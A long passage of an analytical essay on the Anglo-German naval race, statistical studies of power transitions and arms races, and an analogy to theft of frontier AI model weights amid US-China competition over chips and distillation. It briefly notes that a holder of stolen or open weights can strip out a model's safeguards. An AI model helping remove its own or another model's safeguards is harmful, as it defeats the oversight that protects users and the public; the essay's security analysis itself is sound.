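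Ferguson's argument is sound if the question is whether Germany or Britain fought to change the naval balance. But a naval race can still have effects after it ends. The French battleships were in the Mediterranean in 1914 because of decisions taken in 1912, and they would have been there however far ahead Britain was.

Bönker, in 1914-1918-online, goes further. He argues that losing the race added to German leaders' panic about losing their place as a world power, and that without this panic they would not have taken the risks they did in July 1914. Some of them may well have felt that way, and it would explain why a government with the strongest army in Europe behaved as if time were running out. But the recorded arguments for fighting soon are about Russia. Moltke, the man most eager for war, hardly needed the motive Bönker describes, so calling it necessary seems too strong.

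Good evidence also suggests the hostility was fading. Lloyd George told the Commons in July 1914 that relations with Germany were very much better than a few years before. British warships had visited Kiel in June to celebrate the widened canal, and Brock quotes Conservative newspapers that hailed Wilhelm as Britain's friend. Grey reminded the Commons in August that the great powers had worked together to contain the Balkan crisis. The improvement was not enough to keep Britain neutral, but it makes it difficult to argue that the scare of 1909 led directly to the war.

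Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) shifts the focus to the Balkans and the alliances. In Mulligan's summary, Clark blames no single country but criticises the French president for dissembling, the Russians for mobilising early and Grey for putting the Entente ahead of a peaceful settlement. Thomas Otte, who studied the same weeks in equal detail, thinks far better of Grey and worse of Vienna and Berlin. Both historians explain how a murder in Sarajevo led to a general war without relying on the naval race.

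David Stevenson's *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996) gives the buildup of armies, rather than navies, a large part in bringing about the war. After 1910 each increase by one continental power led others to respond, and by 1914 several governments were both readier to fight and more worried about waiting. This is close to Moltke's argument. The army race also gave the German generals a reason to strike early, which the naval race no longer provided. They expected their position to deteriorate soon, and they had a plan that might still work if they used it at once.

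A preventive war looks attractive to a country that is strong enough to win this year but expects to be too weak in three years. This weakens R. W. Johnson's objection, in his London Review of Books review of Ferguson, that Ferguson could not describe Germany both as poised to dominate Europe and as a weak power losing the arms race.

Other historians doubt that Germany was Britain's main concern. Keith Wilson argued that British governments feared Russia more, because it could threaten India, and stayed close to France and Russia to keep the Russians friendly. If so, the German fleet explains little about which side Britain took. Wilson's case is stronger for the earlier diplomacy than for the last week of peace. Harcourt's journal records no minister who wanted to go to war to keep Russia's goodwill, and at one point Grey was looking for grounds to dissociate himself from Russia.

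Kate Epstein has challenged the evidence behind Marder's older account. She points out that he gathered much of it in four weeks at the Admiralty record office in 1938, without free access to the files, and that he had to give vague references. She prefers the work of Sumida and Lambert, who find that the Admiralty never gave up defending the empire in order to concentrate on the North Sea. Her warning is serious for claims that rest on Marder's footnotes. It matters less for Britain's decision in August 1914, because the evidence for that comes from ministers' notes, letters and speeches. The withdrawal of battleships from the Mediterranean in 1912 also fits Marder's version better than hers.

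### The army's money

A different argument is that Tirpitz's spending took money from the army, and that a stronger army might have made the generals less desperate in 1914. Moltke complained in December 1912 that limited finances were letting Germany's opponents get ahead.

If the navy's share of defence spending had stayed at 14 per cent, as in the years before the first Navy Law, and total spending had been the same, the army's share would have been 86 per cent instead of 73. That would have given the army about 18 per cent more money each year.

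The army might not have taken the money. According to a review in the American magazine VQR, Ferguson points out that German conservatives opposed a larger army. They feared that more regiments would make it more democratic by bringing in more middle-class officers and more recruits from the socialist cities. For much of the period, politics as well as money limited the army's size, and that limit gave way only when the Balkan wars frightened people.

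A bigger German army might not have made war less likely. When Germany enlarged its army in 1913, France lengthened military service to three years and Russia pressed on with its own programme. Earlier German increases might just have started the race on land sooner. They might have calmed Moltke or convinced him that he could win.

### If Germany had stopped in 1906

If the Reichstag had rejected the 1906 amendment to the law of 1900 and every later one, Germany's building rate would have fallen to two large ships a year. It would have ordered sixteen dreadnoughts between 1906 and 1913 instead of twenty-six. To keep a 60 per cent lead, Britain would have needed twenty-six instead of about forty-two, saving some £32 million at £2 million a ship. The scare of 1909 would not have happened, because the German yards would have had no four-ship programme to accelerate.

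Britain had agreements with Japan and France by 1906, and Grey authorised military and naval talks with the French during the Moroccan crisis, before Germany had laid down a dreadnought. The agreement with Russia would probably have followed in 1907 anyway. But by Bönker's account the German fleet became a primary British concern only after the bills of 1906 and 1908, and without those bills Britain would probably have regarded Germany as a difficult neighbour with a fair-sized navy and a very large army.

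The naval arrangement of 1912 would have been less urgent. Austria-Hungary and Italy were building dreadnoughts too, so the Admiralty might still have welcomed French help in the Mediterranean. But with no third German squadron to match, the Admiralty could have left more ships in the Mediterranean, and France could have left some at Brest. Grey would then have had a weaker case for his promise on 2 August.

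If Germany had built ten fewer ships, at roughly 45 million marks each, it would have saved about 450 million marks over eight years. That would have paid for some more soldiers and guns, if the conservatives had allowed it, but it would not have stopped Russia from growing stronger or building its railways.

So the crisis of July 1914 could have begun the same way. Austria-Hungary would still have wanted to crush Serbia, Germany would still have had only one dependable ally, and Moltke would still have thought that time favoured Russia. Better relations with Britain might have helped Grey persuade Berlin to accept mediation, but they could as easily have made Bethmann surer that Britain would stay neutral and readier to risk war. A continental war seems about as likely as it actually was.

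Britain's entry would have been less certain. A smaller German fleet would have made a German victory in Europe look less threatening, and Harcourt's group might have held together longer. But the German army would still have marched through Belgium, and the Belgians would still have asked for help. On 2 August, before the ultimatum, the Conservative leaders had written to Asquith that hesitating to support France and Russia would be fatal to British honour and security. Their letter did not mention Belgium. If the Liberals had split, a government more willing to fight would probably have replaced them.

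Britain would therefore most likely have joined the war anyway, perhaps some days or weeks later. Ferguson thinks that even a few weeks of British neutrality could have changed the outcome on the continent, because Germany might have beaten France by then. Kennedy finds Ferguson's picture of Europe after such a victory far-fetched. But the German plan allowed about six weeks to defeat France, and a delay of two or three weeks would have kept the British army out of the battles that stopped the German advance.

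## What later research found about parity, arms races and war

Letters and diaries can show why Moltke wanted a war in 1914, but not whether rivals of nearly equal strength usually fight. Political scientists have studied that question using statistics on many pairs of countries over two centuries. They still disagree, partly because they measure power differently and partly because there have been few wars between great powers.

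### Organski and Kugler's test

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). They looked at the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars, and measured power by national output.

The study took pairs of countries strong enough to contend for leadership and followed them over periods of about twenty years. Two countries counted as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's output. The table counts pairs at war, so four wars can produce five entries.

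| Pair of contenders | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

All five pairs that went to war were among the ten cases of overtaking. If war had been distributed at random across the twenty cases, the chance of this would have been about 1.6 per cent, because only 252 of the 15,504 ways to choose five cases from twenty draw all five from those ten. The other five cases of overtaking stayed at peace, as did every pair that was equal without one country overtaking the other.

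Power transition theorists explain the peaceful half of the cases by adding that war also requires a challenger dissatisfied with the existing order. Their usual example is the United States, whose economy outgrew Britain's in the nineteenth century without a war between the two countries. But dissatisfaction is hard to measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If researchers decide that a country was dissatisfied because it went to war, no evidence can count against the theory.

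Organski and Kugler also found that defeated countries made up their losses in less than two decades and ended up where they would have been without the war. This weakens the case for preventive war, since even a complete victory would give the leading state less than twenty years before its rival recovered.

### Equal in output, unequal at sea

How well Britain and Germany fit the theory depends on what one measures. The outputs compared here are calculated from Skold's figures for national debt and for debt as a share of output. The tonnage figures come from Kennedy and the dreadnought count from Bönker.

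| German strength as a share of British | Around 1900 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| National output | 87% (1898) | 95% |
| Warship tonnage | 27% | 48% |
| Dreadnoughts built, building or ordered | none yet | 58% |

The output figures could be off by several points, because Skold rounded his percentages. The economic historian Angus Maddison, who allowed for differences in prices between countries, put Germany's output about 6 per cent above Britain's by 1913. On the composite index of population, steel, energy and military effort, Germany passed Britain in the first decade of the century. Germany had about 67 million people to Britain's 46 million and made more than twice as much steel. The index leaves out the population and resources of the British Empire, which supplied men, money and food once the war began.

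By Organski and Kugler's 80 per cent rule, the two countries were already about equal when the Reichstag passed the first Navy Law, and they stayed equal through sixteen years of peace. Parity in output can hardly explain why war came in 1914 and not in 1905 or 1911. Germany overtook Britain on the composite index closer to the war, but still years before it.

At sea, Germany never reached 80 per cent of Britain's strength. Even the count of dreadnoughts most favourable to Germany gives 71 per cent. The two countries were therefore at parity in overall power while Britain kept a clear lead in the decisive naval weapon. The output figures are consistent with the view that parity is dangerous. It is harder to argue that a commanding lead keeps the peace, because Britain's lead at sea did not stop Germany from risking a war that Britain might join. However, the lead may have deterred a purely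 naval war, which neither country started.

Choosing between these readings requires knowing which kind of power the people deciding on war had in mind. In Berlin they were thinking mostly of armies, and the rival that mattered was Russia. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg, 2009), a master's thesis at MIT, lists Germany's declaration of war on a rising Russia as a possible preventive war. In the better-known version of the theory, Germany is the rising challenger and Britain the declining leader. Germany can therefore serve as an example of both a rising and a declining state in the same week, and a theory flexible enough to fit both gets little support from either.

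### Parity between all kinds of states

Great powers have fought each other too rarely for confident statistics. Moul (2009), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, nevertheless studied only great powers and concluded that parity encourages war. He starts from the fact that nobody can measure power precisely, which balance-of-power theorists use to argue that parity discourages war.

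Most later researchers widened the sample to pairs of states of any size. This also meant studying smaller events, usually militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes end far short of war.

Sobek and Wells (2013), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 2001 and found that disputes became more likely when one state in a pair overtook the other. The result did not depend on either state being powerful, or on the two wanting different things from international politics. It supports the claim that overtaking is dangerous, but undermines the usual explanation that a challenger's dissatisfaction turns a shift in power into a fight.

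Fogg studied wars instead of disputes, using more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001. He gave more weight to pairs that were strong and close together, such as France and Germany, than to pairs like Oman and Venezuela, which could hardly influence each other. Wars were more likely when relative power was changing fast, and the rising state did not usually start them. Both findings fit the case of the German generals of 1914, who expected to lose their advantage over Russia within three years. However, the sample is less informative than its size suggests, because almost all of the observations are of countries at peace and it includes no more wars than other studies do.

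Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, offered a different reason why equal states might quarrel more. New states tend to appear in the same region at about the same time and then develop in similar ways, so they are likely to be about equally strong. They are also likely to have unsettled borders. The Spanish American republics of the 1820s, for example, were new, weak neighbours that had inherited vague colonial boundaries. A researcher would find both parity and disputes there, but the boundaries alone could have caused the disputes.

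Gibler tested this with several indicators of the conditions under which states had entered the international system. Each one, used alone, removed the statistical link between parity and the start of disputes from 1816 to 2001. He found no link at all between parity and war. He credits a colleague with pointing out that most wars are between states or coalitions of unequal strength.

These results do not directly contradict Sobek and Wells, because Gibler studied equality and they studied overtaking. But he also found that differences in strength between states barely change over time. If so, many of the overtakings in a sample of all pairs must be small reversals between states that were nearly equal all along, and they could reflect the same shared history. Germany's rise was a much larger change. Gibler's work therefore removes most of the general evidence that parity is dangerous, but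 it does not show that Germany's growth was harmless.

### Arms races and escalation

The debate about arms races began with a 1979 study by Michael Wallace, who examined which serious disputes between major powers became wars. For each dispute, he calculated how fast each side had been increasing its military spending and multiplied the two rates, so the result was high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

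Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both the index and the way Wallace had coded his cases. Multiplying growth rates does not reliably exclude a build-up by one side. The product is 80 whether two countries raise their spending by 8 and 10 per cent or by 40 and 2 per cent.

Wallace had also split each world war into many separate disputes. In August 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Russia, France and Britain, making six pairs of enemies. If each pair is treated as a dispute that followed an arms race and became a war, one decision to fight counts as six successes for the theory. Diehl repeated the test for 1816 to 1970 with his own definitions, and the link between arms races and war almost disappeared.

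Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then ran the test with different combinations of arms-race measures and dispute lists, and found a positive and significant link in every one. Her count in the table uses Diehl's measure of an arms race on a larger set of disputes.

| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
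| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl studied only thirteen arms races, too few to settle much. Two more wars would have raised the share that ended in war from 23 to 38 per cent. Sample's figures are more trustworthy, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars did not change them substantially. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states show a similar gap. About 21 per cent became wars after a mutual build-up, compared with 8 per cent without one.

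Sample also noticed that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. The Anglo-German race would have counted as peaceful just after the Agadir crisis of 1911, but the two countries were at war three years later. But allowing more time between a dispute and a war also means counting wars that had other causes, and the war of 1914 began over Serbia.

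In Sample's count, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not escalate to war. But none of the three counts shows fewer wars after arms races, the result one might expect if arming kept the peace. The counts are not a fair test of that idea, because they include only disputes. If an arms race frightened two governments into avoiding disputes altogether, it would not appear in the sample.

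Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. A made-up example shows how large a spurious link could be. Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter enemies and 100 minor ones, and arms races precede 70 of the bitter disputes and 10 of the minor ones. Thirty per cent of the bitter disputes and 1 per cent of the minor ones become wars, whether or not an arms race came first. Overall, about 26 per cent of the disputes preceded by arms races would become wars, compared with about 8 per cent of the others, even though arms races had no effect.

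Arms races then precede 80 disputes, of which about 21, or 26 per cent, become wars. Of the other 120 disputes, about 10, or 8 per cent, become wars. These percentages are the same as Sample's, even though weapons have no effect on war in this example. Her figures may still reflect a real effect of weapons on war, but the comparison alone cannot show it.

Researchers have tried to deal with this by comparing only states that were already rivals. Nioutsikos, writing in the journal *All Azimuth*, thinks the debate still seems to have reached a stalemate, because calling two states rivals does not explain how their rivalry turns ordinary military growth into a race. Historians can follow that process in some detail for Britain and Germany, from Tirpitz's propaganda to Churchill's policy of two ships for one, but they have much more trouble saying how far the race affected the decisions of 1914.

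### When the rising state starts far behind

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argues that a leading state is more likely to attack a rival that is still weak than one that has nearly drawn level. He begins with a standard model of two states bargaining over something both want. The rising state would win a war now with probability p₁ and later with the higher probability p₂. The declining state's cost of fighting is c, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much both care about the future. The declining state will refuse every possible offer and fight if:

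δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is the size of the coming shift in power, with the future discounted. When it is large enough, even getting the whole prize now would not make up for what the declining state expects to lose later. The rising state could promise to stay generous, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was strong. The right side does not contain p₁, so in this simple version the shift needed to cause a war is the same size whether the two states start out equal or very unequal.

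Schub makes the cost of war depend on the opponent, since fighting China would cost more than fighting Nauru. He also adds the assumption that leaders dislike uncertainty, which he measures by p(1 − p), where p is the rising state's chance of winning. This is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.09 when p is 0.1. Both changes make war less attractive near parity, so provoking it takes a larger shift in power there than against a weak opponent, where a small shift may be enough.

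Schub tested this on rivals that were trying to build nuclear weapons. An early version of the study covered 113 such cases and 16 large shifts between major powers. In a pair like Egypt and Iraq, where the declining state had 44 per cent of the two countries' combined strength, the chance of preventive conflict was 16 per cent. It was about 21 percentage points higher in a pair like the United States and Iraq, where the declining state had 98 per cent.

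A nuclear programme differs from a battle fleet in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. A bomb can protect a weak state from a strong one almost at once, whereas Germany's first few dreadnoughts gave it no such protection. Aircraft can also destroy a reactor within hours at little risk of a general war, but a British attack on Kiel would have meant war with the strongest army in Europe.

Still, Schub's argument fits the early years of the naval race better than the theory of parity does. In 1900 Britain had nearly four-fifths of the two navies' combined tonnage and would have lost least by attacking then. Tirpitz understood this and called the period his danger zone. Judging by the inequality, Britain probably did not attack because the Admiralty did not expect a shift large enough to be worth a war.

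The summer of 1914 fits Schub's finding less well. Germany and Russia were much closer in strength than the United States and Iraq, yet German generals still wanted to fight before it was too late. Schub's model allows for this if the expected shift is large, and a two-fifths increase in the Russian army was large. Because the finding is about probabilities, one exception does not necessarily refute it, though this exception was the most destructive war up to that time.

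### Navies and disputes

None of these studies measures power at sea, and until recently nobody had figures for more than a few navies. *Power at Sea* (Crisher and Souva, 2014) covers every navy in the world from 1865 to 2011. It counts active warships able to do physical damage with their own weapons, and records their total tonnage and the number of certain types, including battleships. Their *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends the figures to 2025, corrects errors, and adds twenty variables and a count of ships for landing troops.

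Tonnage is a reasonable measure over a century and a half but a poor one for the years around 1906. When Britain finished *Dreadnought*, its total rose by about 18,000 tons, a tiny fraction of the fleet, and did not reflect the fall in value of all its older battleships. A researcher relying on tonnage alone would see Germany gaining slowly on Britain and would miss the event that made contemporaries think the race had started again.

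Gartzke and Lindsay (2020), in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, used the original figures to ask what navies do for the countries that own them. They imagine moving a battleship's gun turrets to concrete mounts on a coast. Everyone would know what the guns could hit and that they would stay there. On a ship, the same guns can threaten far more places, but they can also sail away, so neither friends nor enemies can be sure the guns will be there when it matters. Gartzke and Lindsay expected this uncertainty to cause miscalculation, and therefore more disputes.

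They compared pairs of states year by year, controlling for military spending, the distance between capitals and other influences. States with unusually large navies fought farther from home and received more foreign embassies. Crisher's 2017 article on naval power and long-distance disputes had reported similar findings about distance. But states with large navies were also involved in more disputes than the same spending on other forces would predict, and the risk rose increasingly steeply as a navy's share of world tonnage grew.

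For a given total tonnage, countries with more battleships tended to have more disputes and fewer embassies, and their disputes took place closer to home. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that admirals were afraid to lose such expensive ships, and note that Britain and Germany were reluctant to send their largest ones near enemy coasts in the First World War. Tirpitz had wanted battleships to make Britain treat Germany as an equal, but on this evidence they were the type of ship least likely to earn a country influence in peacetime.

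The battleship finding calls for some caution, because a handful of great powers owned nearly all the battleships, mostly before 1945, and a count of them may partly reflect great-power rivalry in that period. Governments also build fleets because they expect trouble. Gartzke and Lindsay answer that this would not explain why other states were more willing to quarrel with the fleet-builders, but the same grievance may well lead a neighbour both to arm and to quarrel. The finding also concerns disputes, which are much less serious than wars.

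Gartzke and Lindsay's explanation also only partly fits the German fleet. That fleet could hardly operate outside the North Sea and the Baltic, so nobody doubted where it would be. The British fleet was the mobile one, and the risk theory relied on the weakness they describe, that Britain had promised to protect more places than its ships could be in at once. Britain removed the uncertainty by bringing its battleships home.

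Rising costs may explain some of Germany's gain at sea. Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017) model two rival navies in *Sea Power*, a preliminary draft, and find that the rivals' spending converges as ships become more powerful and more expensive. Convergence can then lead to a general conflict that leaves one navy dominant. This resembles the period from 1900 to 1919, when Germany lost its fleet, but the model does not explain why the war began over Serbia.

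### One war in every sample

Nearly all these studies cover a period that includes the war of 1914. It is one of Organski and Kugler's four wars, and it supplied several of Wallace's 23 cases. But the theories were developed after that war. Organski was writing in the 1950s, when people who thought about rising powers had Germany in mind. A theory shaped by two wars with Germany will fit those wars, so they are not independent evidence for it.

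The statistical significance of Organski and Kugler's result depends on the world wars. In their table, all five pairs of countries at war were cases of overtaking, a pattern with a 1.6 per cent probability of arising by chance. The Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars each account for one pair, so the other three come from the world wars. Without those three, the probability rises to about 15 per cent, above the 5 per cent threshold researchers usually apply.

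Larger samples solve the problem only if the added cases resemble the one being studied. We may learn little about Britain and Germany from a border dispute between two small republics, and 571,000 observations of such pairs do not add a single war between great powers. The cases are also not independent, because governments study earlier wars and change their behaviour. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have also changed the consequences a great-power war would have, although Organski and Kugler found that these weapons made less difference than people assume.

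The findings differ in how much they depend on the 1914 case. Sample's link between arms races and escalation survives without the disputed pairs from the world wars, so the naval race can serve as an example of it, though not as proof that the arming caused anything. Schub's main evidence comes from nuclear programmes decades later and is independent of the naval race, which makes the race a fairer test of his argument than of Organski's. This single test gives a mixed result, because Britain left a weak rival alone when attacking would have been easiest, while Germany attacked a near-equal.

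## What a stolen AI model would transfer, compared with a copied battleship

Anyone could read about the all-big-gun battleship in *Jane's* in 1903, but the German navy needed 26 months to build *Nassau* and had to repeat the work for every later ship. Someone who copied the weights of a leading AI model would have a finished product as soon as the copy arrived, and each further copy would require only more storage.

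Companies keep the size of their best models secret, but a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. A gigabit-per-second connection can move that in a little over two hours. The Chinese hackers who copied American stealth designs took about fifty times as much data, and China still needed years to build its own aircraft.

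Stealing a ship also deprived its owner of it. Britain took the Danish fleet in 1807 and left Denmark without one. A company whose weights leak still has its model, its customers and its research staff, and it may not know anyone has made a copy.

The thief would still have much less than the company. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source ones, whose makers also publish the training data and code. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model therefore legally has what a thief of weights would have. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with its data recipe. With the weights alone, the holder can run the model, strip out its safeguards, retrain it for particular tasks and use its answers to train other models. But the holder can learn little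 from the weights about how the makers chose their data, or which experiments failed before one worked. Much of that is tacit knowledge, which Gilli and Gilli consider the main obstacle to copying modern weapons.

A thief would also have no user feedback or revenue unless it built a business of its own. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training models directly on their users' feedback, and argues that only real revenue brings in more investment.

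| In the naval race | In AI | What a copy of the weights gives the thief |
|---|---|---|
| A finished battleship | The weights | A working model, in as many copies as the thief can store |
| Drawings of the ship | Training code, data and methods | The model's structure, but little about how its makers trained it |
| Guns, mountings and armour | AI chips | Nothing |
| Slips and docks | Data centres and their power supply | Nothing |
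| Designers and skilled workers | Researchers and engineers | Nothing directly, though the model can do some of their work |

The comparison is weakest for slips and data centres. A slip was useful only for building ships, but companies use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones. A chip running the stolen model cannot train its successor at the same time. Models also go out of date much faster than ships. The German navy expected a battleship to serve for twenty years, while the best AI model may be second-rate a season later.

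### Chips and data centres

Running one copy is easy. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have just enough to hold a terabyte of weights. An intelligence agency or a criminal gang could afford eight chips and could use the model for a few important jobs.

Running a model for a whole economy is much harder, even for the company that made it. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

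China's shortage of compute is large. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart of the research group Epoch AI estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. This ratio of roughly seven to one, which the writer Dan Wang also gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

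The gap in data centres is much smaller. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put American capacity at 56 gigawatts and Chinese capacity at more than 24, a ratio of about 2.3 to one. Data centres also do work besides AI, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that China is short of advanced chips and has the buildings and electricity to use more of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to work out that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest,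 in Tennessee. They think Horinger will stay far behind until at least 2028.

In 1909 the British Admiralty overestimated German battleship output because it judged it by Germany's slipways and gun workshops. Counting Chinese data centres today could lead to a similar mistake, because the supply of chips limits computing power however many data centres there are.

Smuggling makes the supply of chips uncertain. According to the opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Chinese companies and the Chinese military now have restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion.

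### A jump and a rate of progress

A theft closes the gap once, and the thief then has to keep up. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the follower starts six months behind and makes as much progress each year as the leader makes in nine months. Without a theft, the gap after t years is 6 + 3t months. A theft reduces the gap to zero, and how it changes afterward depends on whether the thief can build on what it took.

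If the thief's researchers can build on the stolen model as though they had made it themselves, the gap reopens by three months a year and is back to six months after two years. If they can only run the model, their own research is still six months behind. They make nine months' worth of progress a year, so they need eight months to reach the stolen model's level by themselves, and after that they are where they would have been without the theft.

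| Months after the theft | Gap without a theft | Gap if the thief can only run the model | Gap if the thief can build on it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

A real thief would probably fall somewhere between the last two columns. Its researchers could not reproduce the stolen model from scratch, but they could train their own models on the stolen model's answers, and the company that made it could not cut off their access.

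The table also assumes a single theft, but repeated thefts would matter far more. A spy who stayed inside the leader's network could send home each new model as it appeared. With one theft a year, even a thief who could only run the copies would never be more than a year behind.

The new type of battleship produced the jump in capability in the naval race, and the number ordered each year then decided the outcome, because Britain could pay for more.

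### If the stolen model speeds up research

Unlike a battleship, which could not help design its successor, an AI model can do some of the work of AI research. If the stolen model multiplies the follower's pace by s, the follower goes from 9 months' worth of progress a year to 9s. The gap stays closed if s is 12/9, or about 1.33, and the follower moves ahead if s is larger.

The leader has the same model, though, and its twelve months of progress a year already include the model's help. The follower probably has a weaker research assistant of its own, so it gains only the difference between the two models. Suppose the leader's model makes research 30 per cent faster and the follower's old one made it 20 per cent faster. The theft then raises the follower's pace from 9 months of progress a year to 9 × 1.3/1.2, or 9.75, and the gap reopens by 2.25 months a year instead of three.

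The thief would gain much more if research ability were improving so fast that a model six months newer could do several times as much research. But then the leader's next model would also be much better at research, and the thief would soon need to steal again. A thief could also do better if the leader kept its best model out of research for safety reasons and the thief used it for research anyway.

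Compute limits all of this, because a country with a seventh of the leader's chips can run only about a seventh as many copies of the model, and those copies compete for chips with the experiments they are supposed to speed up. It is also unclear how much AI is now accelerating AI research. Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, scored above the previous trend on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but they treat the score as a single data point.

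### The gap in late 2026

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding how much earlier a closed model first matched an open-weight model's test score. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a reasonable guide to how far Chinese companies are behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) points out that the measure leaves out models American companies have built but not released. A thief who took one of those models would therefore advance by more than the published lag.

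Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's findings by date, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports test results from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both groups test cyber ability (skill at breaking into computer systems) separately from general ability.

| Who measured it | What they measured | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
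| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best Chinese open model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The Chinese model in Raschka's comparison is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. The gap has since grown to 93 days only because an unchanged model falls a day further behind every day, as a stolen copy would. Kimi's score had matched an older Anthropic model's, but five days after Kimi's weights came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337.

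Published tests may overstate the open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on seventeen tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Wang's estimate that American companies lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months is also higher than most of the figures in the table.

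A steady lag means the follower is keeping pace. Epoch AI's figure for the lag in general ability rose by one month over seven months. At that rate the follower would make a little over ten months' progress a year, though the rise is small enough to be noise. The nine months in the example may therefore understate the follower's progress.

Mozilla's estimates suggest that open models are gaining on closed ones. Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind, but finds that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8, of a doubling, and open models gain 12/3.9 − 12/5.5, or about 0.9, of a doubling each year. At these rates, they would catch up in about eleven months. None of the other measures shows them catching up on general ability that fast.

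### Distillation and rented chips

Chinese companies have kept pace partly by using American technology. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter commentary *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used for distillation. He writes that the American government and AI companies acted against all three in November 2026.

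Distillation transfers less than a copy of the weights would, because the student model learns only from the answers it sees, but a company can repeat it with every new American model. It therefore raises the follower's rate of progress, while one theft of weights gives a single jump. If distillation supplied two of the nine months of progress the follower makes each year in the example, stopping it would make the gap grow by five months a year instead of three.

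In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation is a standard industry technique and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

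Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation has helped them. Stopping it completely looks difficult. Martindale thinks companies may be able to block direct attempts to distill their models fairly easily, but a distiller can also buy records of other people's conversations with those models.

*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* reports that in November 2026 the American Commerce Department also issued a rule restricting remote access, which means using chips in another country over the internet. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, so they did not have to import them.

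If losing rented chips doubled the time between a Chinese developer's major releases, and each release brought the same improvement as before, the developer would progress at half the pace. In the example, the follower would make 4.5 months' worth of the leader's progress each year and fall another 7.5 months behind. However, the developer might improve its models more with each release, and Chinese companies may find other chips. The chip restrictions would make stolen weights more tempting to a company that was falling behind, but would also leave it less able to run the stolen model or build on it.

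### Known leaks and thefts

No one appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading company's best model. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying leaves the original in place and so might go unnoticed, and a company or government that discovered a theft might not disclose it.

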